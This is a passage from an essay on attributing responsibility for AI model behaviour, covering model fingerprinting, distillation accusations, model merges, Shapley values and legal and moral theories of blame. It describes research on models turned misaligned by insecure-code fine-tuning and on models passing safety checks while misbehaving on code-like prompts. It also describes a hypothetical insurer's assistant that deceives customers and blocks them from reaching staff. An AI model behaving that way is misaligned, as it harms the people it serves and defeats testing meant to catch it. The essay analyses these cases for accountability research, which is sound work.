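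False matches can also outnumber true ones even when a method is accurate. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 undocumented models, of which 100 descend from a particular Llama model. With the error rates that Shang and colleagues report for Llama, the investigator would find 97 of the 100 descendants but wrongly link 198 of the 9,900 other models. About two-thirds of the matches would be false. A match is much more reliable when the investigator already had reason to suspect the model.

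An accuser also needs figures for unrelated models and an analysis that others can repeat. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between how their parameters varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied having derived its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before seeing it next to the figures for unrelated models, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison makes 0.927 look suspicious, but the group's analysis went offline and no neutral party could repeat it. For this reason, modelDNA prints the figures for unrelated pairs beside every score and reports only that a model's parameters are "statistically consistent" with a particular origin.

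The right amount of caution depends on what the result is for. If someone only wants to know whether a model might have inherited a known flaw, a false match just leads to an unnecessary test.

### Why distillation is harder to trace

A student model can be distilled from a teacher without copying any of its parameters, so comparing the two models' parameters may reveal nothing. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore say that their tool cannot detect distillation.

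A model's behaviour offers some evidence of its origin. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned image-recognition models and then distilled each one into a small network with a different design. To test where a small network came from, they distilled it back into the original design and compared the result with the suspected ancestor. The original model classified 90% of images correctly. They detected 76% of the copies with 65% accuracy, but only 36% of those with 49% accuracy. Models can also behave similarly without deliberate copying, for example when two developers train on the same web pages, some of which a chatbot wrote.

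A developer's records can establish who contributed to a model. Hong and colleagues found in a technical report that Anthropic had accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements made up by Claude 3, and that the new model repeated them. Anthropic had made both models. When someone else owns the model whose outputs were used for training, the best evidence may be the owner's logs of who asked it for what. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the leading American companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse of their models.

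This became an international dispute in 2026. Early that year, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

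The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object that these companies broke the American companies' terms of use and hid what they were doing. They describe requests sent through several cloud providers, resellers that disguise users' details, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026). Its embassy in Washington had denied similar claims earlier in the year, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

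Outsiders have little chance of working out who is right. Anyone with two open-weight models can compare their parameters, but only the American companies have complete logs of the requests, and only the Chinese companies know what they trained on. Even proof that a company had collected the outputs wouldn't show how much of its finished model came from them.

If the accusations are true, the American companies have contributed against their will to some of the Chinese models, and to anything others have since built on them. The companies could also contribute more deliberately. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* reports that the agencies advised them to alter their answers to suspected distillers. A company that did this would be choosing part of what the student model learned. If it wanted the student to acquire a particular trait and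 succeeded, it could be responsible for that trait in a way that a company whose outputs others merely copied would not be.

### What an investigator could trace in the three cases

Betley and colleagues described how they made their insecure-code models. But if a stranger had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on the same 6,000 examples and posted the result anonymously, a fingerprint would probably identify only Alibaba. It would not identify the examples that made the model misaligned, or the person who collected them. If the stranger had fine-tuned GPT-4o instead, outsiders couldn't even confirm which model it was based on, because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's parameters.

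The owl case would be more misleading. Every generation started from the same base model, so a comparison of parameters should correctly identify all ten as its children. But they would look like siblings, though each had taught the next. Comparing their task vectors might reveal part of the chain, but the methods described here don't look for it. Without records of which model produced each set of numbers, an investigator would have no reason to connect the tenth model's preference for owls with the first teacher.

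The merge case is the easiest to trace. With the base model and both fine-tunes as candidates, least squares should recover a share of about one half for each fine-tune in the plain average. The investigator would then know who had contributed and in what proportion, but not how much each fine-tuner had shaped the model's behavior. The merged model kept most of the refusing and lost most of the grading, even though the two fine-tunes contributed equally to its parameters.

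## Measuring what each contribution caused

An investigator with all the files can establish that half of Olga's change to the base model came from Ruth and half from Karim. That doesn't show how much either of them did to keep customers from reaching the staff, because a contribution's effect can be out of proportion to its size. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it, another dumps 100 pounds, and it collapses. The porch would have stood if either person had stayed away.

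### Four measures of the same outcome

Suppose Olga had also merged in a third stranger's model, and any two of the three were enough to make the assistant withhold the telephone number. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a case with this structure from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Able, Baker and Charlie all happen to lean on Paul's car at once at the top of a mountain, and it goes over the kerb and rolls down the mountain. Any two of them could have pushed it over the kerb.

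Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Baker and Charlie would still have pushed the car over without Able. The same is true of Baker and of Charlie, so under this test none of the three caused the harm. Each of the three people whose models Olga merged could also truthfully say that leaving out their model would have changed nothing.

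The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, avoids this result. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all occurred and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without the act. Able and Baker were enough together, but Baker was not enough alone, so Able is a cause. By the same reasoning, so are Baker and Charlie. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, apply the test to three walkers who lift a tree trunk off a jogger when two would have been enough. They hold that moral responsibility also requires a reasonable chance to act otherwise.

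The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. The crash would have depended on Able if Charlie had stayed away, which is one change, so Able's degree is 1/2, and so are Baker's and Charlie's. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter's degree is 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides first. When the result is 6–5, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

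The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. Imagine that the contributions arrive one at a time, and note how much each one changes the outcome when it arrives. A contributor's share is the average of these changes over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is the outcome with only the contributions in *S*, and there are *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is

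φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)]

where the sum covers all *n*! orders. In the car example, whoever arrives second pushes the car over. Each person comes second in two of the six orders and therefore has a share of 1/3.

| Measure | Result for Able, Baker and Charlie | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | None is a cause | Would the outcome have changed if only this contribution had been missing? |
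| NESS test | All are causes | Did some sufficient combination need this contribution? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | How close was this contribution to being decisive? |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | What is a fair share of the whole effect? |

A division is fair in this sense if it meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole, changing people's names doesn't change their shares, and anyone who contributes more to every group in one situation than in another gets a larger share in the first. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) explains that only the Shapley value meets all three.

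The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value can also rank people differently. In another of Ferey and Dehez's examples, a bridge that can't hold 16 units of weight collapses under a train weighing 10 and weights of 6, 3 and 3 left by three people. With the train on the bridge, the heaviest weight would have been enough to cause the collapse, and so would the two lighter ones together. All three people have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but their Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the degree of responsibility for ignoring how many of the relevant groups a person belongs to.

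### When contributions interact

In the example of Olga's merge of two models, the investigator might test four versions of the assistant on customers who ask for a human. In this hypothetical test, the base model and the version with only Ruth's change never obstruct these customers. The version with only Karim's change obstructs them in 10% of conversations, and the version with both changes does so in 80%.

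Removing Ruth's change lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.1, an effect of 0.7. Removing Karim's lowers it from 0.8 to 0, an effect of 0.8. These effects add up to 1.5, nearly twice the full rate of 0.8. But adding each change separately to the base model gives an effect of 0 for Ruth's and only 0.1 for Karim's. The remaining 0.7 appears only when both changes are present, so removing them one at a time counts it twice, while adding them one at a time misses it.

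Ruth's Shapley share is the average of 0 and 0.7, or 0.35. Karim's is the average of 0.1 and 0.8, or 0.45. The shares add up to 0.8 because each person gets half of the joint effect. The equal split follows from the condition about names, so no experiment could show that it is right. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez use a weighted version that can divide a joint effect unequally. They show that it corresponds to the Restatement's procedure of apportioning damages first by causation and then by responsibility. A court that thought Karim twice as careless as Ruth could assign him two-thirds of the 0.7.

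Which figures are useful depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to repair the assistant needs the removal effects, which show that taking out either change would nearly solve the problem. If Ruth and Karim had to divide the customer's £4,000 between them, they would need shares that add up to the whole amount, and the unweighted shares are £1,750 and £2,250.

Even with reliable rates, it may be unclear what caused a particular customer's loss. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises the neighbours' risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. When a neighbour catches one, the chance that the spraying made the difference is one in three, so a cold that costs $300 corresponds to $100 of damage from the spraying. The same calculation would work for a fine-tune that raised the rate of obstruction from 20% to 30%, provided that it never prevented an obstruction that would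 otherwise have happened. (Market-share liability, which divides damages according to sales, deals with uncertainty about whose product harmed the victim.)

### What would have happened instead

All these figures depend on what the model would have been like without a contribution, and there may be several possible answers. Without Ruth's file, Olga might have added half of Karim's change to the base model, used Karim's model at full strength, or found another stranger's tutor. Wright and Puppe (2016) describe the same difficulty for a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the limit. If the driver hadn't been going that fast, they might have been driving at any lower speed, or playing golf. In practice, courts change only the condition in question and keep everything else the same. For Olga's merge, this means setting Ruth's change to zero and leaving Karim's at half strength.

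The final outcome may also not reveal which of two possible causes produced it. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If we consider only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two are interchangeable, and each has a Shapley share of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern can single out Suzy only by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, suppose Ruth's model already hid the telephone number, and a second person then fine-tuned it on records that would have taught it to do so anyway. We couldn't tell from the finished model which of them was responsible, but we could from Ruth's original file.

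The NESS test has trouble with such cases too. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea and someone drinking it seem sufficient for a death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. The paper objects that the test never defines what makes a set of conditions sufficient. Wright and Puppe would settle the matter by asking which process ran to completion, according to known causal laws. Doctors know such laws for poisons, but hardly anyone knows them for the inside of a large neural network, so investigators mostly have to compare models with and without a contribution.

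### Estimating the effect of a training stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask the but-for question about stages of training. Let θ_K be the finished model's parameters, and θ_K(0_S) the parameters it would have had if training had skipped every update in stage *S* but otherwise continued. Let γ(*x*, θ) measure how a model with parameters θ behaves on an input *x*, for example by the logarithm of the probability it gives to a certain answer. The effect of the stage is

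τ_S = γ(*x*, θ_K) − γ(*x*, θ_K(0_S))

If the stage was the last one, nobody needs to estimate this. The model without Ruth's fine-tuning is the base model, which anyone can download. But to find the effect of an earlier stage exactly, someone would have to repeat all the later training. Zhang and colleagues estimate it in four steps instead:

1. For each update *t* in the stage, record how it changed the parameters and the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.
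2. Calculate approximately how later training would have enlarged or reduced that change, using the curvature of the loss at each later update. This gives *E*_t, the update's effect on the final parameters.
3. Multiply *E*_t by the gradient of γ, which measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each parameter.
4. Add up the results for all the updates in the stage: τ̂_S = Σ ∇γ(*x*, θ_K)ᵀ*E*_t.

In one test, they removed every 4 from a collection of handwritten digits and put a single 4 back at a known point in training. The method correctly gave that update a large positive effect on recognising 4s. In another test, they divided a model's training on toxic comments into ten stages and looked for the stages that had led it to rely on words for race, gender or religion. When they retrained the model without the three most influential stages, it relied less on those words.

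They also checked the estimates against models that they had retrained with a stage left out. For the handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual effects averaged 0.95. It varied more on harder tasks:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

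These are good results for a method that avoids retraining. But a correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

½*L*_γ*D*_S²e^(2ηΛ(*K* − *t*₁))

Here *D*_S is the total size of the changes that the stage's updates made, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable the training is, and *K* − *t*₁ is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. *L*_γ is larger when the curvature of the loss changes quickly, when the behaviour measure is very sensitive to the parameters, and when many updates remain. The guarantee is therefore strongest for a short, late fine-tune and weakest for pre-training. Unfortunately, people often don't need an estimate for a late fine-tune, because they can test the parent model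 instead.

The method can also miss interactions, because it adds up the effects of separate updates. Suppose Karim had fine-tuned Ruth's model directly, with the same rates of obstruction as before. Even if the method estimated the two removal effects perfectly, at 0.7 and 0.8, it would predict that removing both stages lowers the rate by 1.5, when the rate can't fall by more than 0.8. Calculating Shapley shares from these estimates wouldn't correct the error, because when effects are added, each stage's share equals its separate effect.

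The method also needs a record of every update, the optimiser's state and the training settings. Investigators will rarely find such records in public lineages, where most model pages don't even name a parent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that saved checkpoints might make up for missing records, and leave open whether the method can work for very large models.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

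Karim might want to know which of his help-desk records led the model to keep customers from reaching staff. Many attribution methods compare gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example moves the model's parameters. If moving that way makes a behaviour more likely, the method counts the example as a probable source of it.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this idea on a behaviour with a known source. Nautiyal first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ten examples linking the invented word "frobnitz" to the string "QZXBT". The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, writing several answers to each prompt. During the first 200 steps, some answers that contained QZXBT received a bonus. A good attribution method should have ranked these answers highest.

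Nautiyal's test tool, BehaviorTrace, measured what share of the top-ranked answers had really earned the bonus. It also included a control that ranked answers only by the size of their gradients and used no information about QZXBT:

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of gradients only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

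Both the comparison of gradients and the control did more than four times better than chance, and in two of the three runs the control beat every proper attribution method. This kind of training changes a model only when some answers to a prompt get higher rewards than others. The bonus created such differences, so the methods had found the steps that changed the model. Among the answers from those steps, every method was within about three percentage points of chance, partly because the tool recorded one gradient for each step and so gave all the answers in a step the same score.

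Nautiyal then scored answers individually, and the results were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one saved model scored 0.624 with one set of generated answers and 0.526 with another. The gradients of the string QZXBT itself gave a more consistent signal, but an investigator who doesn't know which words carry a trait couldn't use it.

Retraining worked much better. In an earlier, very similar experiment, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect. The behaviour therefore had a cause in the data, which retraining identified and comparing gradients did not. The evidence comes from one small model and an artificial behaviour, but that behaviour should have been unusually easy to trace. Karim's problem is harder, because every record could contribute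 slightly to a reluctance to transfer calls.

### The insecure-code case

The effect of the fine-tuning is easy to measure because the original GPT-4o is the model without it. Misaligned answers to the eight selected questions rose from 0% to about 20%, a removal effect of about 20 percentage points. The control model fine-tuned on secure code also showed no misalignment, which separates the effect of the flaws in the code from the effect of training on code in general.

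Nobody has measured the contribution of pre-training. If the stories about villains were as necessary as the insecure code, removing them would also have an effect of 20 points, and each would have a Shapley share of 10 points. To find out, someone would have to retrain a base model without the stories. Nautiyal points out that when Vetter and colleagues searched for web documents related to the misaligned persona, they established only a correlation.

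Probably no single one of the 6,000 coding examples made a difference. If any 3,000 would have been enough, each example would have a degree of responsibility of 1/3,001 and a Shapley share of 1/6,000. Leaving out one type of security flaw at a time would be more informative. A researcher could do this with the dataset and a model that allows fine-tuning.

### The owl case

The original model never named owls in 300 answers, so the tenth generation's rate of 21.1% apparently depends entirely on the first teacher. The measured effect of a contributor in the middle depends on what we compare it with. If the fifth generation's numbers had come from the original model instead, the preference would presumably have disappeared, and the removal effect would be the full 21.1 points. But if the sixth generation had learned directly from the fourth, the lineage would have been one step shorter and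 the last model would probably have named owls more often, which would mean that the fifth contributor weakened the trait.

To measure this, an investigator would need each generation's numbers and have to rerun the rest of the lineage. The method from Zhang and colleagues could not identify the teacher. Every student started from the original model, so the teacher's updates were never part of the tenth model's training.

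### The merge case

This case is the easiest to measure because anyone with the base model and the two fine-tunes can build every combination without further training. The published results allow a rough calculation. The base model refused 28.7% of adversarial prompts, the refusal fine-tune 88.0%, the grading fine-tune 0.8% and the plain average 81.1%. Adding the refusal training raised the rate by 59.3 points from the base and by 80.3 points from the grading fine-tune, so its Shapley share is +69.8 points, while the grading training's share is −17.4. For correct harm grades, the shares are +44.3 points for the grading training and −31.9 for the refusal training.

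However, in these figures each fine-tune is at full strength when alone but at half strength in the merge, so the loss of grading attributed to the refusal training may have come from the averaging. Testing half of each fine-tune's change on its own would correct this, but the original experiment did not report such a test.

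## Judging who is to blame

In the invented test of Olga's merge, Ruth's share of the obstruction was 35 percentage points and Karim's was 45. Karim's larger share doesn't make him more to blame than Ruth, and perhaps neither of them is to blame. People often cause harm that they couldn't have known about or couldn't reasonably have avoided.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily (*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*). To judge whether someone was at fault, Thompson asks whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, and Braham and van Hees ask whether they chose freely and had a reasonable opportunity to do something else. Together, these accounts give four conditions for blame. A contributor is to blame for what the insurer's assistant did only if they helped to cause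 it, knew or should have known that it might happen, controlled their own part in it, and had a reasonable alternative.

Someone can meet three of these conditions and still not be to blame. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, an armed man demands a driver's car and says he will use it for a bank robbery. The driver hands it over, and innocent people are injured in the robbery. The driver knew about the plan and helped it succeed, but could have refused only by risking death.

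### Excuses other than ignorance

Olga could point out that people publish similar merges every day, so the insurer would otherwise have used someone else's. Thompson rejects this kind of excuse because, if it worked for one person, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. Braham and van Hees reach the same conclusion using an example of two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. The victim would have died even if the first sniper hadn't fired, but that sniper could have avoided being one of the causes of the death.

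Even if Ruth's part was small, her fault could be serious, because the size of a contribution doesn't determine the seriousness of a fault. Thompson imagines an oil executive whose failures contributed less to a disaster than the actions of the workers on the rig. If the executive neglected a duty, we may still count those failures among the most important causes. Conversely, a contributor with a large causal share may have done nothing wrong.

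A manager at the insurer could say that head office had ordered shorter queues and left them no choice. Thompson observes that officials who say this usually mean only that they didn't choose which options they had. They are like Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The manager may have had to use the assistant, but could still have displayed the telephone number on every screen.

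In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined them for machine learning. The problem of many hands now repeats itself, because a system may include pre-trained models that were themselves built by many people. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the resulting harms as a solvable technical problem. This looks optimistic, at least for models like Olga's, because public lineages are poorly recorded.

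Calling an error a bug suggests that nobody could have prevented it. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was for the software of 1996, since a statistical system will make some mistakes. If developers expect a skin-cancer detector to be right 94% of the time, a single wrong diagnosis doesn't show that they were careless, but a much lower success rate in use might. An assistant that obstructs 80% of the customers who ask for a human might also show carelessness, because a fault that frequent should appear in almost any test that looks for it.

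Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. The insurer's assistant, unlike a bullet, may have a goal. But a guard dog may have one too, and we don't hold the dog morally responsible for a bite. So finding a goal in the assistant takes no blame away from the people around it.

The fourth barrier is the licences and terms of service in which software makers refuse responsibility for what their products do. Olga's licence may affect whether she has to pay anyone, but it can't change whether she was careless.

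### Whether "no one understood it" is an excuse

*Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* describes the usual view that people aren't to blame for a bad outcome if they did not know and could not have known that their actions would cause it. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who tells the staff not to report problems can't later plead ignorance of them.

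"No one understood it" is a poor excuse if it only means that nobody knew how the model worked inside, since people can often predict what a model will do without knowing that. It is a better excuse if it means that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, but whether anyone could have depends on how precise a prediction we demand.

Thompson doesn't require an executive to foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure. It is enough if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because the company rewarded people for finishing quickly. The insurer's case allows several descriptions:

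| Description of what happened | Who could have foreseen it | What it suggests checking |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant told a customer that the number on the insurer's website was out of date | Nobody | Nothing, since nobody would think of it |
| The assistant made it hard to reach a human | The insurer, and to some extent Karim | Whether customers who ask for a human get one |
| The model did something unexpected | Everybody | Nothing in particular |

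Under the first description nobody would be to blame, and under the last every contributor would be to blame for whatever a model does. The middle one is the most useful because it is specific enough to suggest a precaution. The insurer wanted shorter queues and knew that some customers would still need the staff, so it had good reason to check. Karim could foresee that his own version would transfer fewer calls, but not that somebody would combine it with a persistent tutor.

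The insurer's excuse also gets weaker with time. The insurer might have been blameless on the first day, but once customers had complained that they couldn't reach a human, it didn't need foresight to know about the problem. If the customer with the water damage missed the deadline after those complaints, the insurer was ignorant because it hadn't listened to earlier customers.

### How published findings change what people should know

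Van de Poel and Sand point out that we may be unable to learn about some risks of new technologies before they occur. The first person to encounter such a risk has a good excuse, but later contributors may not, because they can learn what to look for from the first person's experience.

Betley and colleagues had no reason to expect that training a model on insecure code would make it recommend antifreeze. Now that they have published this result, a company that trained a model on deliberately flawed code and released it without asking it about anything other than code would be negligent. Cooper and colleagues describe the same change in ordinary software, where new debugging tools and norms can lead people to see an error that everyone once considered inevitable as evidence of sloppy work.

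New findings can also make an old precaution inadequate. In 2025, asking such a model the standard questions might have been enough. Dubiński and colleagues then showed that a model can pass them and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. A careful developer who knows the model was trained on code should now include prompts that look like code. Later developers can't do this if nobody has told them about the code, so an earlier contributor who hides the training data takes away their chance to find the problem.

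It would be unreasonable to expect a hobbyist to follow research as closely as a company that sells models, but a warning on the download page would reach both. Even someone who reads the research learns only about the risks the researchers studied. Ruth used transcripts of patient tutors, and nothing in the research on insecure code or bad medical advice suggests that training a model on examples of patience is dangerous.

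### Whether releasing a poorly understood model is a fault

It is more reasonable to blame developers for taking a risk they should have reduced first than for releasing something whose inner workings they don't understand, since the second standard would put every developer of a large neural network at fault. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for this, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

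Suppose an afternoon of testing would have cost the insurer £300, and without it there was a 5% chance that a fault in the assistant would cost ten customers £4,000 each. The expected loss is 0.05 × £40,000, or £2,000, so the insurer should have done the testing.

The calculation is harder for Olga. Asking her model for a human's telephone number would have taken a minute, but she didn't know that an insurer would use it, and she might have asked thousands of other questions instead. Nobody could have estimated the probability of a trait that nobody had imagined. Still, she could have tried the model in some ordinary conversations and written on its page that she had run only one public test. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the creator of a pre-trained model may share the blame for harm if they don't specify its intended use clearly enough. If Olga made the model look better tested than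 it was, she was at fault for that, even if she couldn't have discovered this trait.

The potential harm matters too. A model that might help someone make a weapon needs more testing than one that writes birthday poems. Releasing open weights also calls for more caution, because the publisher can't recall downloaded copies.

### Whether a contributor could have avoided being a cause

Braham and van Hees turn the idea of a reasonable alternative into a formal test. They define an act's avoidance potential as the number of feasible combinations of other people's acts in which the act would not be a cause of the outcome. Let *sᵢ* be what person *i* did, *A* the outcome and ρ(*sᵢ*, *A*) the avoidance potential. The person is responsible for *A* if both of these hold:

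1. *sᵢ* was a cause of *A* under the NESS test.
2. There was a reasonable alternative *s′ᵢ* for which ρ(*s′ᵢ*, *A*) > ρ(*sᵢ*, *A*).

For example, in the earlier merge of three strangers' models, any two were enough to make the assistant withhold the telephone number. Suppose Olga merges whichever of them she finds, and each stranger can post a model or keep it private. From the first stranger's point of view, there are four possibilities:

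| What the other two do | Would posting be a cause? | Would keeping the model private be a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Both post | Yes | No |
| Only the second posts | Yes | No |
| Only the third posts | Yes | No |
| Neither posts | No | No |

The avoidance potential is 1 for posting and 4 for keeping the model private. If all three strangers post and staying private was a reasonable alternative, all three are responsible. None of them can escape responsibility by saying that the other two models would have been enough.

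Much depends on that "if", because Braham and van Hees leave it to a separate moral theory to decide which alternatives are reasonable. If strangers had to keep every model private that might combine badly with another, hardly anyone could share models. It would be fairer to require them to test a model before posting it. We must also decide whose conduct matters before applying the NESS test. If someone promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, the test counts that omission as a cause of the plant's death, but it also counts the Queen of England's failure to water it. We blame only the first person because of the promise. Likewise, nearly everyone in the world failed to test Olga's model, so we need to know who should have tested it.

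The most serious limitation is that Braham and van Hees assume full information. In their model, people know which outcome would follow from every combination of acts and are uncertain only about what the others will do. Ruth could guess that somebody would merge her model, but she had no idea that the result would keep customers away from an insurer's staff, so she couldn't have compared the avoidance potential of her options. Braham and van Hees call their analysis a first step and leave incomplete information for later work. Until someone extends it, the test works better for clearing people than for blaming them, because we can clear a contributor who had no better option even with full information without asking what they knew.

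### Outcomes for which no individual is responsible

Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* argues that the same conditions do leave some outcomes with no one responsible. In its example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central. They guess differently, and neither is responsible for the failed meeting because neither place offered a better chance of success.

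This verdict depends on whether we include the friends' earlier conversation, when either of them could have asked where to meet. Braham and van Hees similarly argue in their other paper that a committee member who voted against a decision may still be responsible for having joined the committee. Ruth and Karim never had an earlier conversation, so their excuse is better than the friends'. Olga's is worse, because she had both models and could try them together.

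People can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. Suppose a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote decides for Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. Braham and van Hees prove that, in a large class of situations, any procedure without a dictator must allow either fragmentation or outcomes for which no one is responsible. Ruth might similarly be responsible for the assistant's persistence and Karim for its reluctance to transfer calls, but these separate responsibilities don't add up to blame for keeping customers from the staff.

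Philip Pettit goes further and argues that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is. His example is a discursive dilemma in which three workers will give up some pay for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and so opposes the pay cut, but it goes ahead because a majority accepts each claim. Pettit thinks spouses who are angry about the lost pay can blame only the group.

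Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit has left out a necessary fact, which is that any of the workers could have voted no on all three claims and so avoided helping to cause the pay cut. All three are responsible if it would have been reasonable to vote against their own beliefs in this way, but Pettit is right if they had a duty to vote honestly, as a panel of experts might. This reply shows that strange voting results don't by themselves clear everyone, but not that somebody is always responsible. It also depends, again, on the workers being able to see where their votes would lead, and Pettit says they may not have been able to.

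Even if Pettit is right about the workers, his answer doesn't apply to Ruth, Karim and Olga. The spouses can at least complain to an organised group, but the only such group the customer with the water damage can complain to is the insurer.

### Contributions too small to matter

Some models get their traits from thousands of people, each of whom made almost no difference. Galvin and Harris (2014) describe the same structure in climate change, where a single car ride does no serious environmental harm but millions of rides do. If we judged each driver only by the difference their ride made, we would conclude that nobody had done anything wrong.

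The philosopher Derek Parfit used a thought experiment to argue against this way of judging in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the electric current through each of a thousand victims by a tiny amount. No victim can feel the effect of any single button, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody perceptibly by itself.

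Christopher Kutz gives a different explanation in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make. A member of one bomber crew in the raid on Dresden in 1945 made almost no difference to the firestorm, but knowingly joined in destroying the city.

Kutz's principle would cover a group of people who agreed to post thousands of slightly poisoned training examples, even if no single example mattered. It doesn't cover Ruth and Karim, who weren't knowingly taking part in anything together. Parfit's principle covers more cases because it doesn't require an agreement, but the torturers in his example know what their machines do. Suppose a website's users rate chat models, and the ratings gradually lead developers to make models that make it hard for people to leave. A user who has no idea of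 this is quite unlike a torturer, though one who has read about the effect and keeps rewarding such models is a little more like one.

Even then, the person is to blame only if they had a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees contrast a Sunday drive for pleasure with a drive that takes a woman in labour to hospital. Both drives may produce the same exhaust, but it would be absurd to demand that the second driver stay at home.

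### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias started the modern debate in 2004 by arguing that our usual ways of holding people responsible fail when neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do. Matthias concluded that society must then either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap. Later writers disagree about whether the gap exists and, in part, about what would count as one.

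Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, using a dilemma that *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then we were wrong to demand that anyone take the blame, so again there is no gap. This is a good reply to people who want a culprit for every misfortune, but it doesn't help the customer work out which half of the dilemma applies to the missing £4,000.

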